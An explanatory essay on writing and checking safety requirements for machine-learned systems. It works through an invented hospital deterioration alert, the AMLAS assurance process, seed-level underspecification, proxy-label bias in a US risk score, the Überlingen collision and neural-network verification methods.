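Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the reasons behind a design often survive only as oral history. Her keynote paper, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from notes and messages, from tacit context, which nobody wrote down and which people may be unable to put into words. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several groups reported using AI to recover designs from code. They largely succeeded in recovering the modules and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. A trained model's numerical weights probably offer even less to go on. Asking people works if they are still around. According to Shaw, Ford lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, and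 is now trying to hire senior engineers back.

Suppose the hospital notices that its alert ignores lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect a serious infection. The hospital can't tell from the finished model why the developers left lactate out, and whether to add it depends on the reason. If one laboratory's results were unreliable that year, adding lactate now might improve the alert. But the developers may have excluded it because an order for the test mostly shows that a doctor is already worried, in which case adding it would raise the measured accuracy while producing unnecessary warnings.

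The versions the developers rejected are also informative, even if only their number is known. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all with a true AUROC of 0.78, and their measured scores scatter independently around that value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.80 on average, by luck. A test on new data will correct the figure for the version on sale, but it won't show that the developers dropped another version because it failed on young patients, a weakness the chosen version may share.

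### Equal scores, different behaviour

The rejected versions could also have shown how much of the alert's behaviour is accidental. Training usually involves random choices, such as a model's starting weights or the order in which it processes the records, and a number called the random seed fixes them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when only such details change in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data kept out of training.

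In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged about 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to about 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Results on the ordinary photographs did not indicate which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

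The medical experiments followed the same design. Models that performed similarly at detecting eye disease on familiar images differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Another set of models predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, which reflect both the patient's condition and hospital routine, such as when staff order tests. When the researchers altered the timing and selection of laboratory tests in the test data, the change affected models with similar scores on the unaltered data differently. The invented alert might likewise rely on how often nurses measure a patient's blood pressure as much as on the readings, and then go wrong when the ward changes its rota.

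Stress tests check behavior that a single score on held-out data does not reveal. A tester can compare a model's results across subgroups, run it on data from a different setting, or change a detail of an input that should not affect the output and see whether the output changes. For each test, someone has to say what should stay the same, which amounts to writing a requirement.

Later researchers have tried to measure the size of the problem. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, asked how it affects claims that one medical-imaging method beats another. If $SE$ is the ordinary standard error from a limited number of test cases, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods, they use

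$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Adding test cases shrinks only the first term. With $\delta_A = \delta_B = 0.01$, a mid-range value among the published estimates that Sanchez and colleagues collected, the total error never falls below 1.4 percentage points. A method that leads by one point therefore still has about a 24% chance of being no better, however large the test set. In their simulations, a method had to lead by more than about three points before it could confidently be called better. The estimates of seed variation came from test sets of fewer than 200 cases, so Sanchez and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the problem for large test sets, though variation within subgroups could remain substantial.

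A hospital that buys one frozen model can test that model and ignore the others the vendor might have produced. If the vendor retrains the model, the hospital has to repeat its stress tests, because even with the same code and data, a new seed can produce an alert with the same AUROC but different weaknesses. The hospital also cannot find out in advance how much the weaknesses vary, because that takes many training runs, which only the vendor can do.

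More training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Vallon and colleagues trained a model on 68,345 patients, and at some points it still predicted better survival for men with more advanced tumours. They then trained a second version, constrained so that predicted survival could never rise with tumour stage or with eight other signs of poorer prognosis. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.77. They repeated the comparison with 300 random training samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained version did better at 100 and 200 patients, and the two performed alike at larger sizes. The gap between the two versions' predictions for individual patients narrowed as the samples grew, but then levelled off.

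Language models can also differ in ways that a single test misses. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), four leading models did equally well at recognising urgent cases under stress. When the case descriptions contained contradictions, GPT-5 alone reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases. Some difference was to be expected, because these were different models rather than reruns of one training process.

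### Predicting the wrong thing

Underspecification leaves a model's behaviour partly to chance, whereas a badly chosen target pushes it consistently in the wrong direction. The best-known example comes from US programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Health systems choose patients for these programmes using commercial risk scores, which by industry estimates cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used score that was supposed to find people who needed care but instead predicted how much their care would cost.

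Cost is easy to measure, and sick people generally cost more. But unequal access to care meant that less money went on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic illness leads to \$2,000 of spending on a White patient and \$1,500 on a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score to a White patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four, since both cost \$6,000. If $S$ is the score, $C$ the cost and $H$ the number of illnesses, then

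$$E[C \mid S, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid S, \text{White}], \qquad E[H \mid S, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid S, \text{White}].$$

A tester who checks only the first relation finds nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity evaluation would therefore have cleared the model. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* holds that checking the scores by subgroup, on linked claims and clinical data, would have exposed the fault before anyone used the tool. The two views are compatible because the subgroup check compares the scores with illness, and a tester would choose illness as the comparison only if someone had stated that the tool was for finding need.

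Outsiders rarely get the data for such a check. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that most algorithms of this kind are proprietary, so outside researchers can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. Obermeyer's team had unusual access to the details of a live algorithm and to records from an academic hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that these records covered 49,618 primary-care patients, 6,079 of them Black. Doctors could hardly have noticed the fault because they see one patient at a time. That may also be why hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently.

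The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores automatically qualified them for extra help. That share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal scores.

Fixing the system meant retraining it on a new target, which required the vendor's involvement. The vendor confirmed the problem on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then kept the existing inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. At a given score, this reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients by 84%. Changing the threshold would not have corrected the ranking, and adding inputs might have made it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023),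 which revisits the case, shows that when a model is trained to predict a stand-in for the true outcome, an added input can improve its prediction of the stand-in but worsen its prediction of the outcome.

An audit can find a design fault years later if someone has kept the scores and a separate measure of what the tool was meant to find. It may not need many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, though it can only compare targets that somebody recorded.

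The invented alert may have a similar fault. It learned to predict emergency moves to intensive care, among other events, and these moves depend partly on free beds. On a night when the unit is full, a very sick patient may stay on the ward, recover there, and enter the training data as someone who never deteriorated. The hospital can check whether the alert underestimates such patients' risk only if it has kept their vital signs.

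### Writing the requirements afterwards

Because so many of these repairs depend on a requirement, the hospital may try to reconstruct the requirements its alert should have had. It can look at the alert's behaviour, search old documents and interview people.

Behaviour is the easiest to examine and the most likely to mislead. Suppose testers notice that the alert never warns during a patient's first hour in hospital. They write down "no warnings in the first hour" as a requirement, test the alert against it, and record a perfect result. The lack of warnings could be a sensible wait for laboratory results or a fault that leaves new patients unprotected. The test cannot distinguish between them because the testers copied the requirement from the alert itself, and any behaviour would pass a test made this way. Such a description is still useful for detecting changes after an update. Shaw describes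 a semiconductor factory where other teams had come to depend on data that one component collected for internal use, and complained when its engineer changed what it collected. Where users had found a bug and compensated for it, fixing the bug could also cause trouble.

Manuals, contracts and old messages at least come from outside the model, but later readers may misunderstand them. Shaw retells an example about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought this meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. An assessor who found only the written requirement years later could easily make the programmers'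 mistake.

Interviews avoid the circularity if the interviewer asks about the patients and the work, not the model's outputs. Vallon and colleagues found their constraints this way. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature, with the others held fixed, would affect a patient's chance of survival. They kept the features for which a majority expected a consistent direction, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and settled on nine of the model's 23 features. Because the clinicians' answers did not come from the model, comparing the two could reveal conflicts, and it did. However, five clinicians are a small panel and could share a mistaken belief.

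Showing clinicians the outputs works less reliably. In a second experiment, six clinicians compared explanations from the constrained and unconstrained models for 216 patients and chose the one they thought better. They saw the difference more clearly when the two explanations were further apart. A reviewer who looks at individual cases may therefore miss a fault that shifts each prediction only slightly.

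Whoever reconstructs requirements should record where each one came from. Shaw proposes storing every statement about a system with four fields: the property, its value, how credible the value is, and its source. For the invented alert, one entry might give a warning time of at least four hours, with medium credibility, from interviews with ward nurses. Another might give a median warning time of one hour, with high credibility, from measurements on the ward. If the file holds only the second entry, the hospital has a measurement of the warning time but no requirement to compare it with.

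## How are safety and robustness requirements written for a learned system?

Developers who write an alert's requirements before building it can start from the harm they want to prevent, whereas a hospital that reconstructs the requirements afterwards has to start from the finished product. The developers set a limit on how often the software and its users together may let that harm happen. From this limit they derive what the model must achieve, what data they need and which tests they will run. An assessor can later find out why the alert is allowed to miss 5% of patients, not just that it missed 5% in testing.

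*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published by the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the development of a learned component into six stages. Developers first settle what the component has to do for safety. They then write requirements for the model, collect data, train the model, verify it and install it in the larger system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six arguments together make up the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the learned part of a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 items of evidence from the full process. Despite the word "autonomous", several of the York examples are medical systems that advise a clinician.

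### Deciding what must not happen

The first step is to list the hazards. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, written for manufacturers who apply AMLAS in medicine, describes six techniques for doing so. One of them, SHARD, suits systems that pass information along. Engineers ask what would happen if each flow of information were incorrect, early, late, absent, or present when it should not be.

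In the hypothetical hospital, a deteriorating patient goes unnoticed if the alert system gives no warning, and staff have no time to act if the warning comes late. A warning about a healthy patient takes a nurse away from someone else. If a warning comes very early, the nurse may find the patient looking well and so discount the next one. An incorrect warning might be based on another patient's blood test. NHS Digital recommends including clinicians in identifying hazards, because engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to find them all by themselves.

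Someone then has to decide how much of each harm is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest considering the existing system's performance, safety standards, and the views of experts and users. Suppose the hospital's clinicians and managers agree on a limit for the worst hazard. The alert and the nurses together may miss at most 10 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorate each year.

This limit applies to the whole ward, not to the model. AMLAS starts from such system requirements and assumes they are correct, leaving their justification to the wider safety process. If the limit of 10 is wrong, developers could follow all six stages faithfully and still build an unsuitable alert.

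### How many patients may the alert miss?

Let $m$ be the share of deteriorating patients that the alert misses, and $c$ the share of those missed patients whom nurses notice anyway. If nurses act on every correct warning, the hospital's limit becomes

$$1000\,m\,(1-c) \le 10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{0.01}{1-c}.$$

If nurses catch 80% of the patients the alert misses, the alert can be allowed to miss 5%. That is 50 patients a year, of whom the nurses find 40, leaving 10 undetected. But nurses who come to rely on the alert might watch less closely. If their catch rate falls to 50%, the alert can be allowed to miss only 2%, or 20 patients, of whom the nurses find 10, again leaving 10 undetected.

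The model's requirement thus depends on what people do around it, and Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to account for automation bias when setting that requirement. The stricter limit also takes more testing. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, the alert has to flag 149 deteriorating patients without a miss, instead of 59.

Nurses' catch rate is hard to measure. It covers only patients the alert missed, who may be the hardest for anyone to spot, and an alert that misses 5% produces just 50 of them a year. If nurses found 40 of those 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, and the alert's allowable miss rate anywhere from 3% to 11%. The relevant rate is also the one on wards where nurses are used to the alert, and no such ward exists before launch. Developers therefore have to assume a cautious value and plan to check it later.

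The assumption that nurses act on every correct warning matters just as much. An alert that misses 5% gives 950 correct warnings a year. If nurses dismissed one in 100 of them, nine or ten more patients would go unnoticed, and that would use up nearly the whole allowance. The hospital needs a requirement for how staff respond as well as one for the model.

The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's current alert, which correctly flags 500 patients a year and misses another 500. If nurses catch 80% of the missed patients, 100 go unnoticed, but if they catch only 50%, 250 do. If nurses without any alert would notice 80% of all deteriorating patients, they would miss 200. The hospital could therefore be worse off with this alert than without it. When nurses catch only 50% of the patients an alert misses, the alert has to miss fewer than 40% of all deteriorating patients to help.

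### A longer derivation from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, works through an example with more steps. The equipment in the example warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from a camera on the aircraft.

Safety engineers class a faulty warning as a minor failure, because pilots watch for the signs themselves. US guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the equipment allotted the sign detector a share of four failures in 10,000 flights, then halved it because a four-hour flight involves two signs on average. The detector may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

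In the time available, the network examines 12 images. Simple software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so the detector fails only if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i} \;\le\; 2 \times 10^{-4}.$$

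The highest acceptable miss rate for a single image is about $p = 0.124$, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be used in a detector that may miss only one sign in 5,000. Without the derivation, a developer might have spent years trying to reach a much lower error rate for single images than necessary, or accepted one that was too high.

The derivation also says how many test images to collect. To be sure of the network's miss rate to within $\epsilon$, except for a chance of at most $\delta$, a tester needs

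$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent images. Pai takes $\epsilon$ as 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ as one in 1,000, which gives 26,393 images.

The weakest assumption is that the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, much as the hospital alert's successive scores describe the same patient. In the worst case, a network that misses a sign once misses it in all 12 images. A miss rate of 10% per image then means missing 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is good enough for setting the requirements, as long as nobody uses it to verify them.

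That is reasonable only if testers also check the limit for whole signs, using real sequences of images. By the rule of $3/p$, this check takes 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure. The per-image figure gives developers a target, but meeting it does not show that the equipment is safe. Pai also leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without accounting for them.

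### Robustness, false alarms and warning time

Under AMLAS, developers always write requirements for both performance and robustness. They tie these to outputs that affect safety, because the same measured error can have very different consequences. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30. For robustness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing how inputs can vary because of differences within the domain (such as those between patients), outside conditions, and known faults of the technology.

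The table applies this to the hospital alert. All the limits are hypothetical.

| Requirement | Data it calls for | Test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 5% of deteriorating patients, or 2% if nurses catch only half of the misses | Records that show who deteriorated, including patients who stayed on the ward | Run the alert on 59 new deteriorating patients, or 149, and allow no misses |
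| Stay within that limit when any one laboratory result is missing; show "no score" when more than two are missing | Records with the gaps that really occur on wards | Delete each result in turn from complete records, then test separately on patients who never had that blood test |
| Meet the limit separately for men, women, patients over 80 and dialysis patients | Enough deteriorating patients from each group | Repeat the first test within each group |
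| Raise at most 10,000 false alarms a year, about 27 a day | Ordinary patients in their usual proportion | Run the alert silently on live wards and count |
| Count a warning less than one hour before the event as a miss; give at least half of warnings four hours ahead | The time at which each result reached the ward | Replay records in time order and measure the interval |

The second requirement has two checks because doctors tend to order blood tests for patients they are worried about. Deleting a result from a complete record imitates a lost result, but patients who never had the test may differ from those who did. Hawkins and colleagues cite reports that 30% to 80% of values are missing in clinical data, so developers have to decide how to treat the gaps.

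One of their examples, for a model that predicts heart disease, is to estimate a missing blood pressure from the patient's age. The same method would be dangerous in a deterioration alert because it could give a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed a typical reading for their age. An explicit requirement for handling missing values gives a reviewer a chance to catch this danger before training.

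Writing the requirements side by side also shows whether they conflict. An alert that meets the first and fourth would give 950 correct warnings and up to 10,000 false ones, so about 9% of its warnings would be correct. At eCART's moderate-risk threshold, a similar proportion of flags were correct, but it caught only about half of the cases. If the scores of deteriorating and other patients followed bell curves of equal width, meeting both requirements would require an AUROC of about 0.96. eCART's was 0.834, but this is only a rough comparison because that figure was calculated over individual scores.

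The hospital may well find that no available model meets both limits. It could then accept more false alarms, relax the limit of 10, or spend the money on nurses instead. But if the alert missed half of patients, nurses would have to notice 98% of the patients it missed. Without written requirements, the hospital would probably discover the conflict only after buying an alert, when nurses complained about the false alarms or a review found the missed patients.

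### From requirements to data and evidence

A hospital could run every test in the table on an alert that somebody else built years ago, but developers have to decide what data the model learns from (the middle column) before training. Under AMLAS, they write requirements that the data be relevant to the place of use, cover the conditions that occur there, have accurate labels and contain a suitable balance of cases.

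Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance in training data with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use the model for women too. With a written requirement for balance between the sexes, the developers would have found the problem while they could still look for more data. An auditor who finds it later can restrict the model's use or ask for a new model.

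Label accuracy can also matter a great deal. In one study of eye scans, the same model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who discussed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Coverage is harder to achieve because conditions combine in so many ways. For a detector of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations. Developers usually can't collect data for every combination, so they record the gaps and explain why the system is still acceptable. NHS Digital warns manufacturers not to assume that old records from the target hospital are unbiased, because changes in staff, equipment, procedures and patients will have left biases in them.

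Developers then divide the data into three sets. They train on the first and use the second to compare candidate models. A separate team fills the third with difficult but realistic cases, such as bad weather combined with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, and keeps it hidden from the developers. If the developers could see these cases, they might fix the individual failures without fixing the weakness behind them.

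During training, the developers log their decisions and the reasons for them. For the alert, the log might record that they chose a threshold to keep false alarms below 27 a day. Nobody at the invented hospital can explain why its own threshold was chosen, and an entry like this would provide the reason. The verification team then has to check every safety requirement at least once, by testing, mathematical proof or both.

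The last stage covers the model in use. Hawkins and colleagues have developers list the assumptions that the safety argument depends on and arrange for someone to monitor them. Their example is a six-month hospital trial in which an eye-disease system gives guidance but clinicians still make the diagnoses. A similar trial of the deterioration alert would be the first opportunity to measure the nurses' catch rate. NHS Digital wants the manufacturer and the hospital to agree in advance who will monitor the system, since the manufacturer is not always on site and a gradual decline in performance is hard to notice.

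### The collision over Überlingen

Careful requirements can still rest on a false assumption about people. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, so its history shows the limits of specification without the complications of machine learning. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their units coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

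In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) wrote requirements for TCAS II in a formal language. They wanted to show that this was practical for a complex system, and that aviation experts without training in computer science or mathematics could read and review the result. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* shows the part of a later formal model of the TCAS II logic that defines when to class an aircraft as "other traffic". An aircraft belongs in that class if it is on the ground, or if its altitude reports have stopped and either its bearing or its distance is unreliable. A pilot can check such conditions one at a time and object to any that look wrong.

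On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. TCAS II had advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did, although one of them pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The 757's crew followed their TCAS advice, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS was still advising its crew to climb, now more steeply.

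The equipment could reverse its advice in such a situation, so that the crew first told to descend would then be told to climb. But version 7, which was in use at the time, had a known fault in this logic. If one crew flew against its advice and the two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height, the reversal might never come. No reversal came over Überlingen, although European specialists had proposed a correction before the accident.

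The fault removed a last chance to avoid the collision. A timely reversal would have told the 757 to climb while the Tupolev continued down, and could have prevented the collision if the 757's crew had responded quickly enough. The fault did not bring the two aircraft together or cause the Tupolev to descend, and the original advice would have separated them if both crews had followed it.

The investigators found that the main causes were failings at the Swiss air traffic control service and ambiguous rules for using TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. But in a passage FlightGlobal quotes, the investigators note that the design of version 7 "provides only one procedure" after the equipment gives its advice, which is to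 follow that advice.

The reversal fault lay in the specified logic, so equipment that implemented version 7 perfectly would have behaved the same way. Such equipment would have passed verification and failed validation, in the terms used for the hospital alert. The 1992 formal specification came before version 7, so the accident is not evidence for or against it. A formal notation makes it easier to work out what the logic does in a given encounter, but someone still has to think of an encounter in which one crew does the opposite of what the equipment advises. Hazard analysis can prompt people to consider such cases. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists conflicting control actions among the flaws to look for, and the controller and the equipment gave the Tupolev's crew conflicting instructions.

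Version 7.1 of the collision-avoidance system TCAS II, which standards bodies published in 2008, checks whether each aircraft is following its advice. If one is not, the equipment reverses the advice to both. The reversal works only if the crew who get the new instruction obey it within seconds. The later ACAS X systems replace hand-written rules with advice that a computer optimises in advance.

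### Can anyone write the requirements in advance?

After Überlingen, sceptics have good reason to doubt that people can write down everything a system needs to do. Requirements can also contain mistakes. Pai found that the earlier analysis of the taxiing equipment had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, although a warning can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. That analysis had also allowed the network to miss 19% of images and counted a sign as confirmed after five detections. By Pai's formula, a detector that missed that many images would fail about four times in 10,000, twice the limit.

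Even specialists in safety assurance can write an unclear requirement. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, with a simulated delivery vehicle as the example. One requirement is that the vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle" on any mission, with a probability of 0.1. They presumably mean that it may collide on at most one mission in ten, but read literally, the requirement could mean that only one mission in ten has to be free of collisions.

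Both mistakes came to light because someone had written the requirements down. Pai could correct the earlier figures because the team had published its reasoning. If the developers had only trained a network until its accuracy looked good, there would have been no limit to dispute. For the same reason, even an incomplete list of requirements is worth having. The alert's requirements do not cover every hazard, but a test that shows it missing 10% of dialysis patients is still useful.

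The omissions remain dangerous because people may mistake a finished list for a complete one. Shaw describes a chemical plant that built a central control room where operators could monitor data from the whole site, but it gave them less control than the company expected. Experienced operators had caught problems early by noticing smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant, which they could not do from the control room. Nobody would have thought to list smelling the plant as a requirement. Developers can expect to find such gaps only when people start using the system, so AMLAS has them return to earlier stages when a trial reveals something new.

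Requirements are hard to write for a learned system because developers often use machine learning when nobody can specify the task. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of overtaking. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can, but not to "cut in". Learners need a lot of practice to understand what that means, and no one has turned it into a rule that a machine could follow. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty and observe that developers often find it convenient to treat the requirements as implicit in the training data. But safety incidents are rare, so the data contain few examples of the cases that matter most.

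Developers can often specify the result without specifying how to achieve it. Imrie and colleagues require the vehicle to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. They do not specify how it should steer at each moment, because the training is meant to work that out. Likewise, a hospital can say how many deteriorating patients the alert may miss, even though nobody can write a complete rule for recognising which patients will deteriorate.

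This works less well when people cannot agree on what a good result is. NHS Digital calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and says their definitions depend on who defines them and for whom. A requirement that nurses must be able to understand the alert's explanations is hard to test until someone defines "understand". The hospital could require nurses to identify, from the explanation alone, which of a patient's results raised the score. That is testable, but it may leave out much of what the nurses wanted.

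A developer can also complete the whole process and still produce a bad system. Conventional aviation software relies heavily on process. Pai notes that the main guidelines deliberately avoid assigning the software a probability of failure. They require more rigorous development when a failure would be more serious, on the theory that this removes more errors. As Littlewood and Strigini complained, there was little hard evidence of how well such practices work. AMLAS was published before its authors had tested it in a planned series of case studies. Developers have since applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which shows that people can use it, but not that the resulting systems fail less often.

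An assessor should therefore give little weight to the existence of 34 documents and check whether each one is relevant to a hazard. A training log's thoroughness doesn't count in itself, but the log may show that the test patients were kept out of the training data, without which the measured miss rate would mean little. The miss rate matters because it determines how many patients the nurses have to find themselves. If the alert has a miss rate of 10% on the hidden test data, it fails the 5% requirement, however carefully its developers followed the process.

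## What can be proved about a finished model, and what changes if it is built to be checked?

Teams that follow AMLAS may verify a requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including patients no hospital has ever recorded, rather than only the inputs someone tested. Song and colleagues use "verification" for anything from a qualitative justification to a guarantee, which is what a proof provides. But to prove that an alert is "safe" or "robust", someone must first define those words mathematically. Developers also tend to build learned models in ways that make even simple statements about them slow to prove.

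### Two kinds of statement

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the output. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define it for a network that gives each possible answer $j$ a score $f_j(x)$ and chooses the highest. For an input $x_0$ with correct answer $y$, the network is locally robust within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

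$$\arg\max_j f_j(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Distance here means the largest change to any single input, so all the inputs may shift at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. The hospital alert can either warn or stay silent. Suppose it correctly warns about a patient with a pulse of 118 beats per minute and a systolic blood pressure of 92 mmHg, and the equipment can be off by 3 beats per minute and 5 mmHg. If the inputs are scaled so that $\varepsilon$ matches each of these errors, local robustness means that no combination of errors within those limits would cancel the warning.

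A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one patient's data. It cannot succeed for every patient, because a useful alert must switch from off to on somewhere, and a small change in the data of a patient near that point can change the output. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which it has been proved robust. This figure is an estimate from a sample, so the hospital still needs the same statistical rules as before to draw conclusions about future patients, who may be unlike any in the test set.

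A safety property requires the output to lie in an acceptable set for every input in a region $R$, which is defined without starting from a recorded patient. The hospital might require the alert to warn whenever systolic pressure is below 80 and the pulse is above 130, whatever the other values are. A proof would cover every such patient, but $R$ also contains combinations of results that no living person could have. If the property fails only for such combinations, clinicians have to narrow the region and try again.

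### Exact proofs and interval bounds

A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. Engineers call this type a ReLU, and it is "on" when it passes on a positive number. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to ordinary linear formulas, and standard software can quickly find the worst case. An exact verifier works through the possible patterns of on and off to find

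$$\min_{x'}\;\min_{j\ne y}\;\bigl(f_y(x')-f_j(x')\bigr),$$

the smallest lead that the correct answer has over any rival within the permitted distance. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust there. If it is negative, the verifier has found a counterexample, which is a specific input that changes the answer. If time runs out first, the question stays open.

Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of patterns, so a network with 300 such neurons has $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers can rule out most patterns early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

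Interval bound propagation is much faster. It gives each input a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ and carries these through the network one layer at a time. For a neuron with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, the highest possible sum is

$$\hat u = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i l_i + b,$$

and the lowest comes from swapping $u_i$ and $l_i$. If the neuron's limits are both positive, it is always on. If both are negative, it is always off.

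Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. One input $z$, between 0 and 1, feeds two neurons whose outputs are added:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, z+2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -z+2), \qquad y = h_1+h_2.$$

The intervals are 2 to 3 for the first neuron and 1 to 2 for the second, which gives 3 to 5 for the output. In fact, the output is always 4, because the two $z$ terms cancel. The interval method gives too wide a range because it combines the first neuron's maximum, which requires $z=1$, with the second's, which requires $z=0$. Since both neurons are always on, a better method can drop the "max" and cancel the $z$ terms.

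Suppose the two constants are $-0.5$ and $0.5$ instead of 2 and 2, so that each neuron can be on or off. Suppose also that the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 0.75.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for all $z$ from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Case 1: $z$ at least 0.5, so neuron 2 is off | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Case 2: $z$ at most 0.5, so neuron 1 is off | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

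The network meets the requirement. The intervals alone cannot prove this, but splitting the problem into two cases does. The best current tools combine both methods. They calculate quick bounds and stop if these settle the question. Otherwise, they split on a neuron or an input and repeat.

Bounds could also help with missing laboratory results. If a lactate value is missing, software could calculate the range of the alert's score from the full range of possible lactate values, instead of guessing one. If even the lowest score is above the threshold, the software can safely issue the alert without the result. If the range straddles the threshold, the software should show "no score".

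### Training a network so that it can be checked

Ordinary training adjusts a network to give correct answers but does not push its neurons to stay firmly on or off, so Xiao and colleagues changed the training. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits and asked whether changing every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range could alter its answer. They started with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images that an attack program has altered to cause wrong answers, and then added one technique at a time.

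| Technique added | Ordinary accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Removing weights close to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 seconds |
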